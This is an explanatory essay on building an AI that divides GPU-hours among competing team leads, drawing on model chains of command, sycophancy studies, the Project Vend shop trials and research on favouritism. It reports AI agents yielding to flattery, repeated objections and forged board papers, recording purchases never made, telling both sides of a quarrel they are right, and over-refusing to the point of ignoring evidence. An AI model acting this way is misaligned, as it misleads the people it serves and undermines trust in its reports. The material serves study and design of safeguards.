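The companies that make the models have published their own rules on who may instruct them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) sets out a "chain of command". Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, followed by OpenAI's instructions for a particular product, then instructions from the developer of an application built on the model, and then those from users. Quoted text, files and the output of other programs have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. OpenAI has since revised the document, for instance by adding principles for teenage users, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025). The chain of command was still its core when OpenAI published *Our approach to the Model Spec*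 in March 2026.

At the institute, the director would write the developer's instructions. A lead who ordered the AI to ignore them would be like the customer in one of OpenAI's examples, who tells an AI car dealer to disregard its instructions and sell a car for $1. The AI should decline, and it should also resist arguments about how to interpret its higher-level rules, including moral arguments such as a warning that thousands of people will die. Resisting both the orders and the arguments protects the director's cap well.

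It gives much less help with conflicts among the leads. All end users are on the same level of the chain, and when two instructions on one level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. This rule works for one person who changes her mind, but if four leads' messages all arrived as user instructions, it would reward whoever wrote last, and the leads would soon wait until just before the deadline to send their emails. The director can avoid this by having the software pass on the leads' messages as quoted material, which carries no authority. She can then instruct the AI to use the messages as evidence.

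*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, deals more directly with several users. It distinguishes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. An operator can tell Claude how to rank different users and what authority to give each. One user might then be in charge of a project's design and another of its resources, much as in a human organization. The lead who may give orders about repairs but not about hours fits this arrangement. A conversation can also include people who are not principals, other AI agents and documents. Claude should treat any instructions from them as information, while still treating the people decently.

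Under both companies' rules, someone without authority can still matter. OpenAI likewise wants its models to consider the plausible goals of third parties when they interpret an instruction. But neither company's ranking of principals sets how much weight each person's interests should get. An operator at the top of the institute's hierarchy who writes only "be fair to the four leads" has used her authority without telling the AI how to divide anything. These documents also describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its models did not yet fully follow it. The Muses-Bench results suggest the same of both companies' models.

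### Deference to rank

A model may also defer to people whom no policy ranks above the others. In an experiment that Science News covered in August 2026 (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*), AI agents played people of different rank. Those in junior roles were easier to persuade and more willing to carry out unsafe requests.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) describe the experiment in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*. They gave six models pairs of roles such as school principal and teacher, or laboratory director and technician. Human judges agreed that almost all the pairs were unequal in status. To measure persuasion, the researchers took the first two turns of existing conversations in which one person tries to change another's mind, and had two AI agents continue them. The senior agent did the persuading in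 one condition and the junior agent in the other. GPT-5 then judged whether the persuasion had worked, and people who checked a sample agreed with its judgments about 80 per cent of the time.

With all six models, senior persuaders succeeded more often than junior ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, senior agents succeeded in 26.6 per cent of conversations and junior agents in 20.5 per cent. With GPT-5, the figures were 18.2 and 15.7 per cent. Compliance with requests that a model ought to refuse was 2 to 4 points higher when the request came from a superior. The persuasion gap was smaller in larger models, and in most models it narrowed slightly as the conversation went on.

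These effects are small and may not carry over to an allocator. The models were playing roles in a hierarchy, and a model that plays a teacher convincingly should perhaps sometimes give way to the principal. Vijjini told Science News that the models are "simply copying" the dynamics of real conversations. The institute's AI has no such role, and the director could tell it that the leads are not its superiors. The design also doesn't show why senior agents won more often. The persuader and the listener swap ranks between the two conditions, so the senior agents may have argued with more confidence, their listeners may have deferred, or both. The difference matters for an allocator because only deference would still have an effect if every lead sent the same text.

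Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating deference. They put job titles next to the authority levels but reversed the usual order, so that a junior employee or intern often had the highest authority. They told the models that authority came from owning the task, not from the title. Three models did as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy in carrying out the instructions dropped by 6.7 points, which suggests that it still relied partly on titles. Most of the models tested could set rank aside, but a director can't tell whether hers does without checking. Even a small bias would add up, because it would favour the same senior people every week.

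Telling a model to disregard status can remove the gap between senior and junior persuaders, but it can also make the model very hard to persuade. When Vijjini and colleagues described authority bias to GPT-5 and told it to show none, the gap fell to 0.2 points, mainly because GPT-5 refused to be persuaded by anyone. Success fell below 2 per cent for both groups. An allocator that reacted this way would give almost no weight to evidence, and a lead whose run really had crashed could not get it to reallocate even an hour. The smaller open models stayed persuadable under the same instruction but kept most of the gap.

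### Checking that people are who they say they are

All these rules assume that the AI knows who is writing. A message that begins "This is the director" doesn't prove that the director sent it, because any lead can type those words. Journalists have used forged authority to mislead an AI that ran a shop in their newsroom. Making the model more suspicious would only partly solve the problem, because it would also turn away the real director, as the models that refused authorized users did.

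It is safer for software outside the model to determine who has authority. In OpenAI's system, the application that sends a message labels it as coming from the developer or a user, and nothing the user writes can change the label. The institute's software could similarly check each person's login, label their messages with their name and the subjects on which they may give instructions, and block any change to the cap that did not come from the director's account. If a lead wrote that "the director has agreed to this", the AI would treat the statement as a claim that it could confirm with the director. OpenAI recommends such a check whenever the source of an instruction is unclear and acting on it could cause serious problems. Yang and colleagues also favour checks outside the model and a record of where each piece of information came from.

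A login proves who somebody is, but not that what she writes is true. The lead with the crashed run may be who she says she is and still exaggerate the hours she needs. Authentication can also fail if someone corrupts the people who run the accounts, as the Albanian case suggests.

### Whether seniority should count

Ranking people by seniority is the simplest way to fill in the hierarchy, but Yang and colleagues argue that in real use, encoding seniority alone "risks reinforcing organizational power asymmetries". The ranking of job titles in Muses-Bench is part of the test setup, not a recommendation.

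Strict precedence would make this severe at the institute. Suppose the most senior lead asks for 700 of the 1,000 hours and the next most senior asks for 300. The two junior leads then get nothing, however good their projects are, because the rule ranks one more hour for a senior lead above any number of hours for a junior one. Senior people also tend to have had more resources in the past, so they have more results to point to. The rule would make that advantage permanent, and an AI would apply it every week, whereas embarrassment might restrain a human manager.

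Seniority has some merit as a criterion because it is easy to verify and hard to fake, and lobbying can't change it. Senior staff also often know more, and they may have to answer for the results. But they can give the AI what they know as evidence, which it can compare with the logs, and if a junior lead knows more about a particular run, the junior lead's view should prevail. Accountability is a reason to let the director set the rules, but not a reason to give a senior lead's project more hours.

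Yang and colleagues would instead derive authority from task ownership, delegation and consent, under a written policy that others can audit, and let users contest the AI's decisions. The institute would still be unequal, because the director would choose the weights and could favor a friend. But her choice would be written down, where the other leads could object to it, whereas deference that a model has learned from its training data appears in no policy. If the director also ran a project that wanted GPU-hours, she would be both principal and claimant, and the AI couldn't tell from her messages which role she was acting in, so somebody else would have to set the weight for her project.

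## How flattery and pressure move a language model

Once the institute's software has checked who is writing, a lead can no longer pass off a request as an order. She can still praise the AI, describe how upset her team is, or repeat the same claim until the AI gives in. She doesn't need authority to use these tactics, because they exploit the model's tendency to agree with whoever is writing.

A lead may flatter the AI to get extra hours, and the AI may flatter a lead by telling her that her project is excellent and that she is right to feel short-changed. The AI's flattery may do more damage, because it has no immediate downside and each lead may take an agreeable reply as a promise.

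### How training rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that the people who compare answers during training tend to prefer those that agree with them. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Social Sycophancy* that preference datasets, the collections of these comparisons that developers train on, reward sycophantic answers.

Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time. The odds in favour of agreement are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. The scoring model picks up this preference, and a penalty, β, limits how far the main model strays from its earlier behaviour in pursuit of a higher score. If the model agreed half the time to begin with, the standard method pushes it towards

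odds of agreeing = 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 1, the model agrees 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. With β = 0.2, the odds of agreement are 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, so the model agrees 88 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, it agrees 98 per cent of the time.

The economist Canice Prendergast described a similar problem among people in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A firm asks an employee to investigate something but has no objective way to check her report, so it relies on her boss, who compares the report with his own impression. If she has some idea of his impression, she has an incentive to move her report towards it. Suppose a technician's measurements suggest that a project needs 100 hours, but she knows that her boss thinks it needs 200. If her bonus shrinks as her report gets further from his estimate, she reports 200, and he learns nothing from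 her measurements. This can happen even if he isn't vain. A bigger bonus makes her work harder on the measurements, but it also gives her more reason to echo him, so the firm may do better to pay her a flat wage.

People who rate a model's answers often cannot check everything, so they judge partly by what they already believe. This can teach the model to agree with whoever it is talking to. An AI that talks to four team leads can then echo four different opinions.

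Approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who built Muses-Bench.) They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how often it flattered people who asked for advice. These are the averages for the three models, in per cent:

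| Stage of training completed | Gives up a correct answer | Echoes the user's opinion | Flatters in giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 67.8 | 71.7 | 47.2 |
| Imitating sample exchanges | 54.9 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| Learning from compared answers | 52.3 | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Finished model | 52.1 | 92.9 | 78.4 |

Flattery in advice rose by 31 points when the models were trained on sample exchanges, then changed little in later training. Training on comparisons of answers, which most researchers blame for flattery, raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The sample exchanges may teach flattery because their authors wanted the answers to sound helpful and polite. Earlier models wrote some sample answers of this kind, so the models could also have learned flattery from them.

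Two of the models then went through a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. One of them, OLMo 3, echoed users' opinions 82 per cent of the time before this stage and 94 per cent afterwards. Under Prendergast's model, the stage ought to have removed the incentive to agree, because it resembles replacing the boss's impression with an objective measure. But getting calculations right may give a language model little practice in disagreeing with people.

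All three models are much smaller than commercial ones, and companies may train more heavily on user approval. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after public complaints about sycophancy. The results still weaken the case for blaming sycophancy on users' taste alone, since developers choose the sample exchanges.

### Praise, persistence and sympathy

Flattering a model can work. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for things it was supposed to refuse, in 28,000 conversations. Some requests used a classic persuasion technique, such as praise, claimed authority or a smaller request first. On average, the techniques raised compliance from 33 to 72 per cent. These figures don't carry over directly to an allocator, because GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and breaking a rule on request differs from misjudging how many hours a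 project needs.

Researchers have studied persistence more. In the test of whether models give up correct answers, Yang, Zehr and colleagues asked each model up to 1,000 questions about mathematics and medicine. Another model then objected in four increasingly forceful steps, from a plain contradiction to a citation. The finished models gave up correct answers at rates between 43 and 68 per cent. Some of this may have been reasonable, because the later objections included arguments and sources that looked like new evidence. An allocator should change its mind when a lead gives it a good reason, but here the model had been right and could have checked the objection against its own working.

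An allocator usually hears objections only from leads who want more, since a lead who got more than her fair share has no reason to write back. Repeated objections also make a concession likely, even if the AI refuses most of them. If each objection has one chance in five of winning a concession, a lead who objects four times has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one, and a lead who objects ten times has an 89 per cent chance.

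Instructions can make a model less likely to give in to pressure. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model with several personas, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic, by having a user repeatedly defend a wrong answer. The objective persona made the fewest incorrect changes to its answers, and the strongly sycophantic one made the most. However, how readily a persona changed its answers did not reliably predict how generously it judged users' work. A director whose AI has been instructed to hold firm on facts may therefore still find that it overrates every proposal.

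Emotional appeals seem to work best on models that developers have made friendly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites research in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. The warmer models were especially likely to confirm a mistaken belief when the user sounded sad. At the institute, a lead who writes that her students are in tears might get more agreement than one who only reports the same crash. The students' distress may be a good reason to reply kindly and explain the decision, but it is little evidence of how many hours the run needs.

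A model can be kind without giving in to pressure, although some tests count kindness as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) separates warmth from a change of judgment and looks for models that weaken an earlier conclusion under pressure. Its researchers wrote deliberately cold replies to score well on an older benchmark. The replies passed, but most failed a test of whether they gave the user the support the situation called for. An allocator trained only to avoid sounding sympathetic could treat the leads badly and still give in to them.

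### Telling both sides that they are right

Cheng, Yu and colleagues built the older benchmark, ELEPHANT, to measure social sycophancy, their term for a model's tendency to protect the user's self-image when criticism would be more useful. It uses posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. Readers blamed the writer, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Across eight models from 2025 and earlier, the AI cleared the writer in 42 per cent of the cases where readers had blamed them (range 18 to 65 per cent). Cheng (2025) and co-authors also found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulating somebody.

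A later version of the benchmark, *ELEPHANT*, comes closer to an allocator's problem. It uses quarrels in which readers had sided with the writer, and retells each one from the other party's point of view. Models saw the two versions separately. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the wronged party and the party at fault that they had done nothing wrong.

Suppose the institute's AI does this with the four leads, who each write to it in a separate conversation. One lead complains that long-term projects have had more than their share, and the AI agrees and promises to move 200 hours to short-term work. Another complains that short-term projects keep taking her hours, and the AI agrees and promises to protect them. It can't keep both promises, and the following week whichever lead loses can quote the AI's message saying that she was right. If the AI tries to keep all its promises,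 it may allocate more than 1,000 hours on paper, and the leads won't find out until Friday which of them have none.

A human manager might make the same mistake, but would probably remember the first conversation during the second. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't do this unless the software gives it a record of what it has told other people.

Klem and Peters repeated the two-sided test on newer models in May 2026, with 1,000 quarrels. They reached each model in two ways, through the programming interface that developers use and through the company's consumer app. This is how often the models cleared both parties, in per cent:

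| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

An organization building an allocator would normally use the programming interface, where three of the four did much better than the older models' 48 per cent average and DeepSeek did much worse. Those three had higher rates in the consumer apps, possibly because the apps add instructions to be warm and supportive, but the study could not identify the cause. If such instructions matter, a director who tells her allocator to be friendly and encouraging could undo some of the improvement.

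The models could give only one of two verdicts, so they may have cleared both sides in some quarrels because nobody behaved badly. That would not explain why the rates vary so much between models given the same quarrels. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a model given a strongly sycophantic persona cleared both sides in 63 per cent of 1,591 cases. DeepSeek did so at a higher rate without being told to flatter.

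Newer models also praise people less. Klem and Peters report an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 each held 20-turn conversations with a simulated user. Through the API, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 out of 3 for praise and sycophancy, and GPT-5 averaged 0.77. More reasoning before answering may help as well. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, by Wang, found that DeepSeek R1, an older model that reasons at length, was less inclined to side with both parties. Klem and Peters had switched reasoning off for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which might partly explain its poor score. A director could compare a model's results with reasoning on and off before paying for the slower setting.

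### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

These experiments measure what models write. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a model that also controlled a shop's prices and stock. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and not to let its balance fall below zero. It chose the stock, searched the web for suppliers, set prices and kept notes. People from Andon Labs did the physical work, and the customers, who were Anthropic employees, wrote to Claudius on Slack.

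The employees soon talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, which many other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a fashion for them. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought many cubes and sold them at a loss.

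Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. When somebody pointed out that employees made up nearly all its customers, it praised the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had agreed with the critic as readily as with the people who wanted discounts, and other allocators that give in to whoever wrote last may do the same.

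The same model refused to order sensitive goods or help make harmful substances, even though employees tried hard to persuade it. It may have had firm limits on dangerous requests because its training covered them, whereas giving a discount looks like ordinary helpfulness. A request for 20 more GPU-hours looks just as harmless. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius too quick to grant requests, but not every loss came from pressure. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

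### A manager with the same weakness

For a second phase, Anthropic replaced Claudius's model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The company also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both became more realistic.

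The shop also got a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved more than 800, about eight times as many. Some of the generosity also moved from discounts to refunds and store credits. The manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole revenue from a sale.

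Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of its manager, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so its second opinions were not very independent. An institute that used a second AI to approve its allocator's exceptions could have the same problem. The institute would also need to count every kind of exception, since an allocator told to grant no extra hours could instead grant longer deadlines or a better place in the queue.

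The business did recover. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports steady weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic credits the procedures with much of the improvement, along with better tools and firmer instructions, but it made many changes over the same months and had no comparison shop without them. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, so the second phase is not a clean measure of how much firmer Claudius had become.

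False claims remained a problem. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company supported a particular choice, and Claudius believed it. Claudius then confused naming the manager with appointing one and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. The project's supervisors stepped in. A lead at the institute could gain in the same way by claiming that everyone in her building supported her request, though a login system would let the AI count those who had actually written in.

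### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In late 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tried to break it. Wilkins recounts the trial in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius began with $1,000. At first, people had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval. It initially resisted the reporters and firmly refused to order a games console. Then the newsroom opened the conversation to about 70 journalists.

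Over about 140 messages, one reporter appealed to ideals that Claudius might be expected to share and persuaded it to make everything free for two hours as an experiment. A colleague then claimed that charging for goods broke company policy, and the prices stayed at zero. Others talked Claudius into buying wine, a live fish and the console it had refused to order. Seymour Cash, the manager, ended the giveaway. The first reporter returned with forged papers in which a supposed board suspended the manager's powers and told the shop to stop seeking a profit. The manager objected for a while and then accepted the papers, and everything became free again. The organizers closed the shop after three weeks, when it was more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

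The manager stopped the first giveaway, so it helped somewhat against persuasion. It failed against the forgery because nothing outside the two models checked whether the board had really met. Claimants can also attack an allocator by hiding instructions to it in the documents they submit, which doesn't require persuading it of anything.

The reporters were trying to make the shop fail, and they worked harder at it than most people who want something from an AI. But they stood to gain only snacks and a good story. A lead whose project depends on 300 GPU-hours has a stronger reason to send 140 messages, and she could have her own AI write them. In other ways the institute would be harder to exploit. The shop's owner paid for each concession, so other customers had no reason to complain, whereas the other three leads at the institute would lose hours and would probably protest. Even so, a model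 that gives in to each protest in turn would end up with the allocation that the last protester wanted.

### Shops and bargains in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the vending machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a new test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to mislead Vendo, an Andon agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One journalist forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and called a request official, but Vendo refused the request.

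This looks like progress since the newsroom, where forged papers had worked. But the Fortune staff were also asking for things such as firearms and marijuana, and Petersson said he was relieved that illegal goods were not easy to get. Vendo may have refused because of what the letter asked for, without detecting the forgery, and the first Claudius had also turned down sensitive orders. Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. An allocator should ignore that request from a claimant but obey it from its principal, so a refusal is reassuring only if the model correctly identifies who is asking.

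Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests than with the tricks. When dozens came in at once, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything in a rush the night before the conference. Several leads who each write often could cause similar confusion at the institute without meaning to apply pressure.

Andon also runs a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). By September the shop was short of customers and losing money (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026), so its losses are poor evidence about haggling. A staff dispute there is more relevant. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder (Stan, *An AI store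 manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). An allocator that has forgotten a rule can't hold to it under pressure, so the institute's software should show the AI the director's policy before every decision.

In Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bargained with each other to buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, some of whom told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. Once the researchers allowed for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. (The strength of the model did make a difference, but that is a matter of unequal powers of persuasion.) So a claimant may gain little by taking a harsh tone with a Claude model, and more by opening with a high demand. The institute's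 AI would then have to watch for leads who ask for 400 hours in the hope of getting 250.

Current models differ widely in how easily a sales pitch fools them. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. Overall, they bought an obviously fake bargain 37 per cent of the time, but Claude Opus never did.

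## Favouritism and unequal powers of persuasion

An allocator that resists flattery and pressure can still give a lead too many hours because of who she is or how well she argues. If she hasn't lied or applied any pressure, the other leads may have no misconduct to cite when they object.

### Ties at head office

Firms that own several businesses divide money much as the institute divides GPU-hours. Head office has a limited sum to invest each year, and the manager of each division wants more of it. *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) tests whether a tie to the chief executive helps a manager get more money. Their working paper (2011) covers 224 large American firms from 2000 to 2008, with 888 divisions and 1,105 divisional managers. Two people had a tie if they had both worked for another firm or sat on its board, held degrees from the same university,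 or belonged to the same nonprofit organization, such as a club or a charity.

Managers with a tie to the chief executive received 9.2 per cent more capital, about $5.3 million a year. The comparison allowed for the division's size, performance and investment opportunities, and for signs of the manager's ability. Duchin and Sosyura also looked at managers who kept their jobs when the firm changed its chief executive, because their ties changed while they ran the same divisions. They estimate that about two thirds of the extra capital came from decisions made after a manager's appointment. The rest came from chief executives putting people they had ties with in charge of divisions that already received more.

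A chief executive may have good reason to trust a former colleague's forecasts, so the extra money does not prove favouritism. At firms with weak governance, such ties were associated with less efficient investment and a lower firm value, which is consistent with chief executives helping their friends. But at firms whose earnings outside analysts found hard to forecast, ties were associated with more efficient investment and a higher value, so there they probably gave chief executives useful information. An AI that can read every project's usage logs has less need to rely on personal trust. If one lead keeps getting more hours than the logs justify, favouritism is the more likely explanation.

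It is less clear whether formal rank helps. Duchin and Sosyura found no significant effect of board membership or seniority. *Division Manager Lobbying Power and the Allocation of Capital* (McNeil and Smythe, 2009) found that long tenure, a board seat and top-executive status helped managers compete for capital. Firms whose managers differed more in these respects were also worth less.

Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied a single conglomerate, but they had five years of planned and actual allocations to its 22 business units. All the unit managers overstated their capital budgets. The paper reports that the more powerful and better-connected managers got larger shares of unexpected cash and increased their investment by about 40 per cent more than their peers. According to Duchin and Sosyura, an earlier version of the study found that power had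 little effect on planned investment. At the institute, the nearest thing to unexpected cash is the block of hours that a crashed run leaves unused on a Wednesday, and the AI should probably be most careful when allocating those hours.

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, trace favouritism to the same lack of objective measures that encourages employees to echo their bosses. When a firm has to rely on a supervisor's judgement, the supervisor can act on personal likes and dislikes. In *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of chief financial officers, top managers also relied heavily on their own opinion of each manager's ability, even though they knew about opportunism in the divisions.

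Weak parties can also gain from lobbying. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein model managers who lobby to raise their bargaining power. The chief executive may buy them off with investment money instead of higher pay, and as a result strong divisions end up subsidizing weak ones.

### What a model infers about a claimant

An AI allocator that keeps notes on its conversations could come to favour the lead with whom it has had the most pleasant ones, much as a person might favour an old friend. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that earlier rapport shifts an AI agent's later choices.

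An AI may also act on information that nobody asked it to consider. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI agents access to an invented user's profile or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The 32 users differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods, but all were named Alex, and the agents always chose from the same 200 options. Over 325,000 trials, eight of the 13 agents systematically recommended more expensive options to richer users, even though the requests were the same.

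Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. On average, the flights it recommended to rich users cost $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, and the insurance cost $284 a month more. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. The agents mostly steered rich users towards more expensive options. Compared with recommendations made without any personal information, the recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for rich users and only $14 a month less for poor ones.

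Some of this gap may be good service, since richer people may well want a better seat. But the gap remained when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The gaps for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 shrank to about $20. An exact price limit worked better than the word "cheapest" and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

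Hiding the user's finances removed most of the effect, but hiding other details did not. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid the user's employment, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40 per cent, apparently because the agent relied more on the financial details it could still see. Similarly, if a director removes job titles from the leads' messages, the AI could still find other clues to the leads' status.

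In the experiment, agents advised one user at a time. Nobody else paid when an agent picked a more expensive flight, so the results cannot show how these models would divide a fixed supply among several people. They do show that models can act on what they infer about someone without being told to. Suppose a lead mentions in passing that she has just won a large grant. The AI might give her more hours because her project now looks important, or fewer because she can afford to buy her own. Either policy could be reasonable, but the director should decide which one the AI follows. One small model, GPT-5-nano, read the financial information but barely used it, so this behaviour is not inevitable.

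Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) review earlier research on hiring in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They report that AI systems for finding candidates still favour names associated with white people and with women, and put Black men at the greatest disadvantage. They add that progress on race and gender has not extended to educational background.

The effect of an author's name can depend on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had models grade identical texts under different author labels. Claude scored the study's "Chess" text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored the "Cournot" text 0.28 lower under a rival's label. A director who changed the name on one request and saw no difference could therefore miss a bias that affects another request.

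### Order, length and style

When an AI knows nothing about the author, the form of the text can still affect its choice. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders. Human judges made the same choices without knowing who had written what. This is how often each group chose the item with the AI-written description, in per cent:

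| Item | AI that wrote the description | Human judges | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Scientific papers | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Scientific papers | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

People also liked some of the AI's abstracts and plot summaries, so part of the models' preference may reflect quality. The gap between the models' preferences and people's is large only for products, where people preferred the human version. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and the models are now old. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts, so the models were not just choosing AI text over careless amateur writing.

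Later tests found similar preferences in other kinds of writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), AI judges favoured AI-written stories and disagreed substantially with human judges, although neither group knew who had written each story. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred AI-written summaries to human ones, even when the AI summaries came from a smaller model.

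Laurito and colleagues suspect that AIs favour AI-written prose partly because it shows few signs of its author's race, class or nationality, though they have not separated this effect from a preference for the style itself. If they are right, a lead who writes in a dialect or in her second language could lose hours because of it, and could regain them by having a model rewrite her request. Laurito and colleagues call the price of such help a "gate tax", since people would have to pay it just to get a fair hearing from the AI.

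The order of the texts can matter as much as their content. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data and found 27 sets of comparisons that recorded which text came first. In the median set, order decided 40 per cent of the items, meaning that the model picked the same position again after the texts swapped places. The preferred position varied widely between models, with one choosing the first text 92 per cent of the time and another choosing the second 89 per cent of the time. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, larger models tended to prefer the last summary they saw and smaller ones the first. At the institute, a lead could gain hours just because the software puts her message at the top.

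### The choice of assistant

Once all the claimants use AI to write their requests, the result may depend on which AI they use. A lead would gain most from using the same model as the institute if models preferred their own prose, but the evidence on whether they do conflicts. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models screening CVs preferred versions they had written themselves, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Pagan and colleagues put the rate of this preference at 67 to 82 per cent against human versions. But a model that prefers its own CVs to human ones may prefer AI prose in general.

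Żatuchin separated the two explanations by checking whether each model chose its own text more often than other models chose it. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. A difference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, so any special preference the models had for their own text was small compared with the taste they shared.

Pagan and colleagues tested more recent models on job applications. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the eleven then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Letters from two small models that run free on a laptop did worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters did best, scoring 0.45 points above average when the evaluators saw only the letter, but 0.12 above when they also saw the CV. Some preference for a model's own letters remained, at 0.22 points for DeepSeek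 V4 Flash and almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5.

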